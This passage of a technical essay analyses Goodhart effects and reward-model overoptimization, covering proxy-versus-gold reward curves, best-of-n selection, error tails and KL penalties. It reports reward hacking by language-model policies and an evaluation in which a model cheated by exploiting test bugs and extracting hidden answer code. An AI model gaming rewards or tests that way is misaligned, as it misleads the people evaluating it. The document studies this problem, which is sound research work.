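The experiments also do not show what happens when a reward model fits its comparisons exactly. Even the smallest proxy had about 33 parameters per comparison, but the researchers seem to have trained the reward models for a single pass through the data, which would rarely produce an exact fit. The steady improvement with size is therefore consistent with double descent in the first stage but is not evidence for it.

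In theory, the true reward can recover after falling. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible shapes for the true reward as optimization increases. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. They call the last shape "reward grokking". They also state a theorem that best-of-n allows at most one turning point, but a simple example contradicts it.

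Rank all of a policy's answers by proxy score. Suppose the top 0.01% are good, the rest of the top 1% are bad, the rest of the top 10% are good, and everything below that is bad. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer then changes as follows:

| Answers drawn, n | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 450 | 5.5% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% |

The true objective can recover if the very highest-scoring answers happen to be good. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, the true reward can also fall and later rise when there are three or more quantities to trade off, though with only two it can change direction only once. Neither case gives a reason to expect a recovery. In linear regression, test error falls a second time because extra features let training fit the noise with smaller weights, but nothing similar makes the highest-scoring answers good again.

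### Curves from 2024 to 2026

The same rise and fall appears in later experiments with other kinds of proxy. Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A curve quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result supports the general shape more than the exact formula.

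Developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model uses to check each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies with rubric rewards and tested them on a different kind of question than they were trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), policies learned to write stories. A judge model compared two stories by the current policy, and training made the preferred one more likely. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes, provided the gold standard as Elo ratings, which summarize wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.

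| Task | Highest gold score | Gold score later |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 31.2%, near step 240 | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| Science questions | 67.5% | 50.4% on average over steps 400–600 |
| Stories, judge with 4 billion parameters | 803 | 501 at step 460 |
| Stories, judge with 8 billion parameters | 1,507, at step 460 | No comparable ratings after step 460 |

The last two rows come from separate sets of comparisons, so their ratings are not on the same scale. Both judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing. By the end of the medical run, the proxy score had risen to 72%, but the gold score had fallen below its level at step 240.

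The run in the last row had no measured fall in gold score, but there is also no evidence that the score would have kept rising. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before judging, the largest policy peaked near step 130, the middle-sized one near step 320, and the smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the rated period. This contrasts with the earlier finding that policy size hardly affected the peak, though that comparison used KL instead of training steps.

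Results can also differ between models. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits simple equations to reinforcement-learning runs. It reports that held-out reward levelled off together with training reward for one small model but lagged behind it for two others, and it treats the lag as a sign that those two were exploiting features of the training reward. None of these works describes a run in which the gold score fell and later climbed to a new high.

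Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of selection can do harm. Whether selection does harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour bad answers among the highest scorers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes this using the tails of the scores, which the next section covers.

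A recent evaluation shows how far a score can diverge from the ability it is meant to measure, even in a leading model. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of a task. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how the evaluators treat such attempts:

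| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They also don't show why the model cheated, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The figures are a current example of the gap between proxy and goal, but they don't show that more optimization widened it.

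### Whether the floor of the training loss makes the difference

Training error cannot fall below zero. Many different models can reach zero, and the implicit bias of the training method often leads to one that predicts well. A learned reward usally has no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors further. On this argument, that difference explains why a perfect fit is often harmless in supervised learning while harder optimization against a reward model is not.

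Experiments that limit the proxy score support the argument. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) capped the reward during reinforcement learning and found that lower caps substantially reduced reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward's errors. Increasing the KL penalty tenfold had a similar effect, lowering the proxy score while raising the rate at which the policy's answers won comparisons.

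Capping the reward is not enough to prevent overoptimization. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used a verifier that accepted or rejected each answer, so no answer could score higher than an accepted one. The verifier sometimes accepted wrong answers. During training, the share of test answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five repetitions, although these were small runs of 320 sampled answers each.

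In that experiment, correct answers and accepted wrong answers tied for the highest reward, and training favoured the wrong ones. Their initial frequency may explain this. In the simplest mathematical model of this kind of training, when two answers earn equal reward, the one that starts out more common becomes increasingly common relative to the other. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so the same tendency could have favoured wrong answers, though the experiment did not isolate this cause.

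Supervised learning has similar exceptions. Adversarial training and diffusion models both have losses that cannot fall below a minimum, yet fitting them closely did harm. A limit on the objective only makes it possible for several solutions to score equally well, and the result depends on which solutions those are and which of them training tends to find. Capping a learned reward seems to help by stopping the policy before it reaches the scores where the reward's errors dominate, but it can't do so if bad answers already reach the cap.

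### Errors that stay fixed while the answers move

The other structural difference is that training a policy for longer changes the answers the reward model scores, while the reward model's errors stay the same. Training an image classifier for longer changes its parameters but not the photographs it will be tested on. More optimization of a policy therefore selects answers that benefit from the reward model's errors, without correcting them.

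The medical run in *Rubric Dropout* is consistent with this, since the gap between proxy and gold scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points after the peak. If the problem is movement away from the original policy, limiting that movement should help, but the evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-n that limits how far the policy moves, and its performance doesn't decline as n grows. However, the KL penalty brought no such benefit in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

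In the story-writing experiments, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 as Raychev and colleagues relaxed the setting that keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy moved further, and over the period they measured, most of that movement was an improvement. Moving away from the starting point is therefore not harmful in itself, but it does harm when it takes the policy to answers that the reward model overrates.

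One test of this explanation is to retrain the reward model on the new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) alternated between training the reward model and optimizing the language model against it, and found that overoptimization diminished from one round to the next. This supports the view that much of the harm comes from keeping the reward model fixed while the answers change.

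### How far better reward models and fresh data help

The strongest reply to the Goodhart argument is that developers can improve a poor proxy by training a larger reward model, collecting more comparisons, and repeating the process on the policy's latest answers. All of these steps help, but the strength of the reply depends on how much they help.

A reward model larger than the policy it trains can be useful. In Raychev and colleagues' main comparison, the best reward model for a policy of four billion parameters had 14 billion, the largest size they tried. Across their runs, doubling the reward model's size was associated with an increase of 116 to 136 Elo points, depending on the type of reward model. They warn that this summarizes a small set of runs and does not predict the gain from further doubling.

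A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In the same experiments, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Similarly, an earlier version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

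This matters for double descent because the improvement it describes is in accuracy on a fixed distribution. A larger or longer-trained reward model may predict new comparisons better, yet the policy optimized against it may still do worse. The ranking of the judges is less certain. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the gold judge answered immediately. When a different, larger model compared the resulting stories, it preferred those from the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

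Repeating the two stages can, in theory, help without limit. Gao and colleagues calculated the gain from splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, the highest possible gain after k rounds is k times as large as after one, because every round repeats the gain of the first. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.08 to 4.3. The iterated experiments did not match this prediction, since their improvements began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

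Collecting more comparisons also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as a choice among normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain cannot exceed

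$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data can't identify an answer better than the best of those. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the bound is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. The formula also implies that the KL a developer allows should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

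Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and its square root fitted much worse. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, so its limit doesn't apply to comparisons collected on the policy's new answers, which are the most likely to expose the current reward model's errors.

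Larger reward models and fresh comparisons don't correct mistakes that the source of the comparisons makes consistently. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. The story-writing experiments show that a gold standard can miss something readers would care about. In one setting where the immediate-answer judge produced the higher gold ratings, 94% of the stories in the policy's highest-rated batch began with the same line.

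## Picking the best candidates by a noisy score

Language models trained against a reward model often get better and then worse, but the experiments don't show why some errors in a proxy do this and others do not. A simple mathematical model answers part of the question. Each candidate has a true value G, the goal, and a score

$$M = G + X$$

where X is the discrepancy. The optimizer discards every candidate that scores below a threshold m. Optimizing harder means raising m, and the average G of the remaining candidates shows whether this helps. The candidates could be job applicants, research plans or the answers of a language model, where best-of-n selection works in nearly the same way.

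In the simplest version, X is independent of G, so a candidate's true value reveals nothing about its error.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that G and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Stricter selection then has these effects:

| Share of candidates kept | Average score | Average goal | Correlation of score and goal among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
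| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| One in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

At every level of selection, half of the winners' average score is luck, so their average true value is lower than their average score. Harder selection still raises that average true value. It only weakens the correlation between score and true value among the winners, because their scores lie close together just above the threshold while their true values still vary widely.

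El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, for normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the candidates kept goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. They estimate that the score remains informative until the share kept falls to about e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the discrepancy between score and goal, divided by that of the goal. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.99 before selection, ε is about 0.14, and this share is one in 50 billion.

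### Why large errors matter so much

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the effect of selection depends mainly on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, which describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In several of their examples, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 1/2.

Compare the best possible candidate, with G = 1, and the worst, with G = 0. To reach a threshold m, the best needs an error of at least m − 1 and the worst needs an error of at least m. The table gives the number of times more likely the best candidate is to pass, for three distributions of the error:

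| Distribution of errors | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | Over 10^65 | Over 10^400 |
| Exponential, mean 0.1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Power law: the chance of exceeding x is (0.1/x)³ | 8 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, the best candidate's advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises, and the average goal approaches its maximum of 1. With exponential errors, raising the threshold from 2 to 10 reduces every candidate's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of candidates who pass stays the same. The average goal levels off at about 0.90, which is a weak Goodhart effect.

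With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks towards nothing. An error of 10 is hardly rarer than an error of 9, so passing a very high threshold reveals that a candidate had a huge error and almost nothing about its true value. For any threshold above 1.1, the average goal in this example is exactly m/(2m − 1):

| Threshold | Share kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
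| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

The fall after the peak is a strong Goodhart effect, although score and goal have a correlation of 0.96 before selection.

Past the peak, a higher score among the selected candidates even suggests a lower G. A candidate that passes because of a power-law error exceeds the threshold, on average, by an amount proportional to the error it needed. At a threshold of 2, passing candidates with G = 0 have an average score of 3, while those with G = 1 average 2.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and G among the selected candidates can be as low as −1/2, even when the discrepancy is tiny.

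They suggest that selection can become counterproductive once the share of candidates kept falls below roughly ε, which is 14% for a correlation of 0.99. This rule is rough, since ε is 0.3 in the table above but the average goal peaks when 8% of candidates are kept.

One remedy is to combine several scores whose errors are independent. Averaging them reduces the typical error, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the average still has as heavy a tail as the worst of them. They point to robust statistics for better methods, and the median is a simple one. With the power-law errors above, a single score is too high by 1 or more in one case in 1,000. The average of five scores is too high by that much in about one case in 17,000, and their median in only one in 100 million, because at least three of the five scores have to be too high by that much at once.

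### When the goal has extreme values too

Real goals may not have an upper limit. For example, a few research plans could be worth thousands of times as much as a typical one. If large values of the goal are more common than large errors, a candidate with a very high score is usually very good, so picking the highest scorer works well.

Suppose the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−p) for the goal and x^(−q) for the discrepancy, so the discrepancy has the heavier tail when p is greater than q. If p − q is between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas imply that the average goal grows without limit, in proportion to m^(1−(p−q)), and the correlation among the selected stays positive. They are therefore wrong to state that the correlation turns negative as soon as p exceeds q.

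*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post, gives the correct condition. It proves that the average goal returns to its value before selection if the discrepancy's tail is heavier than exponential and the goal's tail is lighter than the discrepancy's by more than a linear factor. For power laws, this means p exceeds q by more than 1. Conversely, it proves that if the discrepancy's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit, whatever the goal's tail.

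The harm can also start very late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with p = 6, q = 2.5 and ε = 1/256, the goal begins to fall only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

### The goal cannot fall below its starting average

In all these cases, selection never lowers the average goal value. A better candidate needs a smaller error to pass, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Selection therefore either shifts the mix towards better candidates or leaves it unchanged. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof.

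Independent errors therefore can't produce the outcome in Sohl-Dickstein's warning, where the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimized anything.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selection can drive the goal to minus infinity, but their proof requires the discrepancy to depend on the goal. In their construction, the goal is always negative, with an average of −1, and the discrepancy has a heavier tail for worse candidates. Its mean is still zero and its variance is the same at every value of the goal, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the dependence. Very high scores come mostly from very bad candidates because their discrepancies are the most extreme.

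However, the typical goal value of the selected candidates falls extremely slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. When the threshold is a million times the standard deviation of the discrepancy, fewer than one candidate in 10^20 passes, and the average goal value of those that pass is still between −3 and −4.

### A reported double descent of the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also report a curve that looks like double descent. They again let the goal lie between 0 and 1, but gave the discrepancy a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normal. They could not solve this case by proof, so they computed the average goal numerically. When the discrepancy had a standard deviation of 1/4, the average rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before. If this were right, optimizing harder could undo the harm from overoptimization even when the errors are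 independent.

They caution that the results were sometimes noisy because the computer had to handle very small numbers. With a standard deviation of 1/16, the average goal never fell, but its rise slowed and then sped up again. With a standard deviation of 1/2, the double descent was more pronounced, but they had less confidence in the calculation. They leave a proof as an open question.

The second rise can't last, because a log-normal tail eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The advantage of the best candidate over the worst therefore shrinks to zero, as it does with a power law, and the average goal must return to 1/2.

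The shape of the distribution also makes a temporary second rise unlikely. Let s be the standard deviation of the discrepancy's logarithm, which is about 0.24 when the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 1/4. The graph of the log probability density bends downward for discrepancies below e^(1−s²), which is about 2.6, and upward for larger ones. A higher score implies a higher average goal if the graph bends downward over all the discrepancies a candidate might have, and a lower average goal if it bends upward over all of them.

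A candidate with score M must have an error between M − 1 and M. The average goal at a given score therefore rises until the score reaches 2.6 and falls once the score exceeds 3.6. Any reversal would have to happen between those two scores. Direct calculation shows none, only a single peak:

| Threshold | Share kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 3.25 | 1 in 18,500 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 0.84 |
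| 10 | Fewer than 1 in 10^20 | 0.78 |
| 100 | Fewer than 1 in 10^80 | 0.57 |

Rounding probably caused the reported second rise. Appendix F of the paper computes the chance of a large error by subtracting a number very close to 1/2 from 1/2. In standard computer arithmetic, the result becomes exactly zero once the true value is below about 10^−16. With a standard deviation of 1/4, this happens for errors above roughly 4.1. As the threshold rises from 4.1 to 5.1, the worst candidates disappear from the calculation first because they need the largest errors. Just below 5.1, only candidates with a goal near 1 remain, so the computed average climbs to 1 whatever the true average is.

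This explanation also fits the other two cases. With a standard deviation of 1/16, the rounding begins while the true average is still rising, so the curve just rises faster. With 1/2, the rounding begins at errors of about 13, after the true average has fallen a good deal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang checked their result by replacing the integrals with sums, but that wouldn't remove the problem if the sums used the same formula for the tail. The formula also omits a factor of √2, which changes the spread of the errors but not the argument.

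A log-normal discrepancy therefore produces an ordinary peak followed by a very slow decline. But the goal can fall and then recover when errors come in separate clusters. Suppose a clerical mistake adds 5 points to 1% of scores, chosen at random, and all other scores are exact. Candidates scoring above 0.9 have an average goal of 0.91. Above 2, only candidates with the mistake remain, and their average goal is 0.50. Above 5.9, only the best of those remain, and their average is 0.95. The goal recovers because all the remaining candidates have the same error, so the score ranks them correctly again. A developer would need to know that the errors have this form before counting on a recovery.

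### Penalizing distance from the original model

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether the usual KL penalty on a language model protects the true objective. They found that it does when the errors are independent and light-tailed, because the best policies under the penalty reach an arbitrarily high true objective as it is relaxed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward but do no better on the true objective than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

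KL divergence fails here because it barely increases when a policy shifts a little probability onto very rare answers. Suppose the original model's answers exceed a reward of t with probability t^(−3). A new policy behaves as before, except that once in a thousand times it gives an answer with a reward above a million, which the original model did only once in 10^18 times. The KL divergence is only about 0.03, yet the average reward rises by about 1,000 or more. If the policy instead gives an answer with a reward above a trillion once in ten thousand times, the divergence falls to 0.007 and the average reward rises by about 100 million. Because the other answers are unchanged, the true objective barely changes if large errors cause the extreme rewards.

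If rewards are normally distributed, a divergence of 0.03 can raise the average by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without bound while the divergence shrinks to zero, so no limit on the divergence is strict enough to prevent this.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A developer who improves a model using its own sampled answers will never see an answer that appears once in 10^18 samples, unless training reaches it through intermediate steps. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for an outcome no worse than the starting point, although a developer who trained a model to make it safer would have gained nothing.

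### When errors depend on the candidate

Most of these results assume that a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, which is rarely true. A reviewer may judge ordinary research proposals well and still approve a bad one written to persuade. The error then depends on the kind of proposal, and selecting for approval favours the kind that fools reviewers. Adding reviewers helps little if they all share the same weakness.

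Without independence, even light-tailed errors give no guarantee. Let G be normal with variance 1, and let the score have a normal error with standard deviation 2. If every candidate has such an error, those scoring above 10 have an average goal of 2.1, and this average rises without limit as the threshold rises. Now suppose that only candidates with a goal between −1 and 1 have errors, and the score is exact for all others. This score is more accurate, but the average goal above a threshold of 10 drops to about 0.6, and it can't exceed 1 in the limit. Candidates with a goal above 1 now need a goal above 10 to pass the threshold, while mediocre candidates can still pass with a large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* warns that assumptions that intuitively seem sufficient often are not.

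The essay *Constructing Goodhart* attributes Goodhart effects mainly to trade-offs, and argues that unrelated noise of roughly constant size is no reason to stop maximizing a proxy. Its example is the story of Soviet factories judged by how many nails they made. Adding machines raises the number without affecting the quality of each nail. Using a smaller mould also raises the number, but makes the nails smaller and eventually useless.

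According to the essay, a randomly designed factory would be as likely to have a mould that is too large as one that is too small, so pursuing the proxy might improve both number and size. But real organizations have usually made every improvement that requires no trade-off, and can then improve one measure only by worsening another. In a commenter's example, the goal is x + y but resources require x² + y² = 2. A manager who starts at x = y = 1 and maximizes x alone ends at x = 1.41 and y = 0. This lowers the goal from 2 to 1.41, even though the example involves no heavy tail and no chance.

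Feedback from users can also make the errors depend on the candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes. The test used to choose the algorithm gave the user's original taste ten times as much weight as it should have, so it underestimated this change. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction across the candidate settings. The best of the 100,000 settings had a true value of 56,539. The setting with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986.

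### Benign Goodhart effects without independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the selection model to errors that depend on the goal. They call a Goodhart effect benign when the correlation between score and goal vanishes among the selected candidates, but their average goal value still approaches its maximum. The normal-distribution example at the start of this section is benign.

Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy, and c their covariance, which is positive when better candidates tend to have larger errors in their favour. If goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and a is greater than b, then for high thresholds

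$$\mathbb{E}[\,G \mid M > m\,] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The average goal therefore grows without limit, while the correlation falls in proportion to 1/m. The condition that a exceeds b keeps a + c positive. If instead a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and stricter selection makes the goal steadily worse. But in that case the developer has chosen a bad proxy, because score and goal are negatively correlated from the start.

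Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a positive covariance lowers the average goal and a negative one raises it. This is true at a fixed threshold, but the order reverses when we compare groups of the same size. With a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Covariance c | Average goal per unit of threshold | Average goal of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.53 |

A positive covariance spreads the scores out, which raises the cutoff for the top 1%. The last column applies to someone choosing ten applicants out of a thousand.

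In their other example, the errors are heavy-tailed and the average goal is 1. Candidates with a smaller goal tend to have larger errors, so selecting for high scores favours the worst candidates. In one version, only one candidate in 400 scores above 20, and the average goal of those candidates is about 1/400. As selection gets stricter, the average goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Independent errors can't cause this kind of strong Goodhart effect.

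Majka and El-Mhamdi report that the goal falls faster in this example when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This seems to contradict the results for independent errors, but it also holds only at a fixed threshold. By their formulas, the average goal of the selected candidates is approximately the share of candidates kept, however heavy the tail. At high thresholds, the discrepancy determines almost the entire ranking, so stretching or compressing it changes the scores but not which candidates rank highest. The harm in this example comes from the dependence between goal and discrepancy.

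### From tails to a limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues base much of their case for a limit on AI optimization on these theorems. They argue that avoiding a strong Goodhart effect requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal. They consider a thinner tail unlikely for general-purpose AI because the proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. They therefore consider a strong effect a plausible default. We cannot measure the tails because nobody can write down the true goal.

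The condition is stricter than the theorems require. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential case, the goal never exceeds 1 and the discrepancy has a thicker tail, but the average goal levels off at 0.90 and never declines. With normal errors, the average goal rises to its maximum. When errors are independent, the average goal falls and stays lower only if the discrepancy's tail is heavier than exponential and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions.

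Their claim that developers can't rule out a harmful tail is better supported. The score in the power-law example has a correlation of 0.96 with the goal, and a test on a few dozen candidates would hardly distinguish it from a safe score. To observe the relevant errors, a developer would have to know the true value of candidates as extreme as those that selection will eventually produce. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a strong effect is the default. The theorems also don't support the worst outcome that Maier and colleagues describe, in which the goal decreases without bound, unless the errors depend on the goal. An argument for that outcome has to explain why the worst candidates would receive the largest errors. A heavy tail alone doesn't explain this, but trade-offs or persuasive but bad answers could.

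One proposed limit is to restrict a model's capacity. In supervised learning, this could increase test error, which peaks when a network is barely able to fit its training data.

### Benign Goodhart effects and benign overfitting

A benign Goodhart effect and benign overfitting share a word but have different causes. In the selection model, the score has no ceiling, and the goal keeps improving because large errors are rarer than good candidates with moderate errors. In benign overfitting, training error reaches its minimum of zero, and the harm is small because the model stores the noise in directions that new inputs rarely share. That explanation depends on the covariance of the inputs and the training method's preference for small weights, neither of which matters in the selection model, and it doesn't involve the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal.

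The assumption of independence also fails completely for perfect fits. If the score is the negative of the training error, every model that fits the data exactly has M = 0. The discrepancy is then X = −G, so the goal determines it exactly. The score can't be used to choose among perfect fits, and raising the threshold above 0 would leave no candidates.

Maier and colleagues nevertheless say that the same reasoning applies to the gap between a training sample and the full distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang are more cautious, regarding overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law but admitting that their work falls short of explaining it. They say it is unclear how likely training is to produce each setting of a network's parameters, which they would need to know to apply their model. They list as open questions whether their approach can explain double descent or the success of models that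 fit their training data exactly.

The comments on *Constructing Goodhart* show what can go wrong without such an explanation. One commenter gave overfitting as a straightforward example of Goodhart's law and predicted that a network with far more parameters than data points would most likely fail on new data. The person who replied agreed that overfitting fits the essay's causal model, but said that most remedies for it don't carry over to Goodhart problems in fields such as management. Neither of them questioned the prediction, although such networks had been predicting new data well for years.
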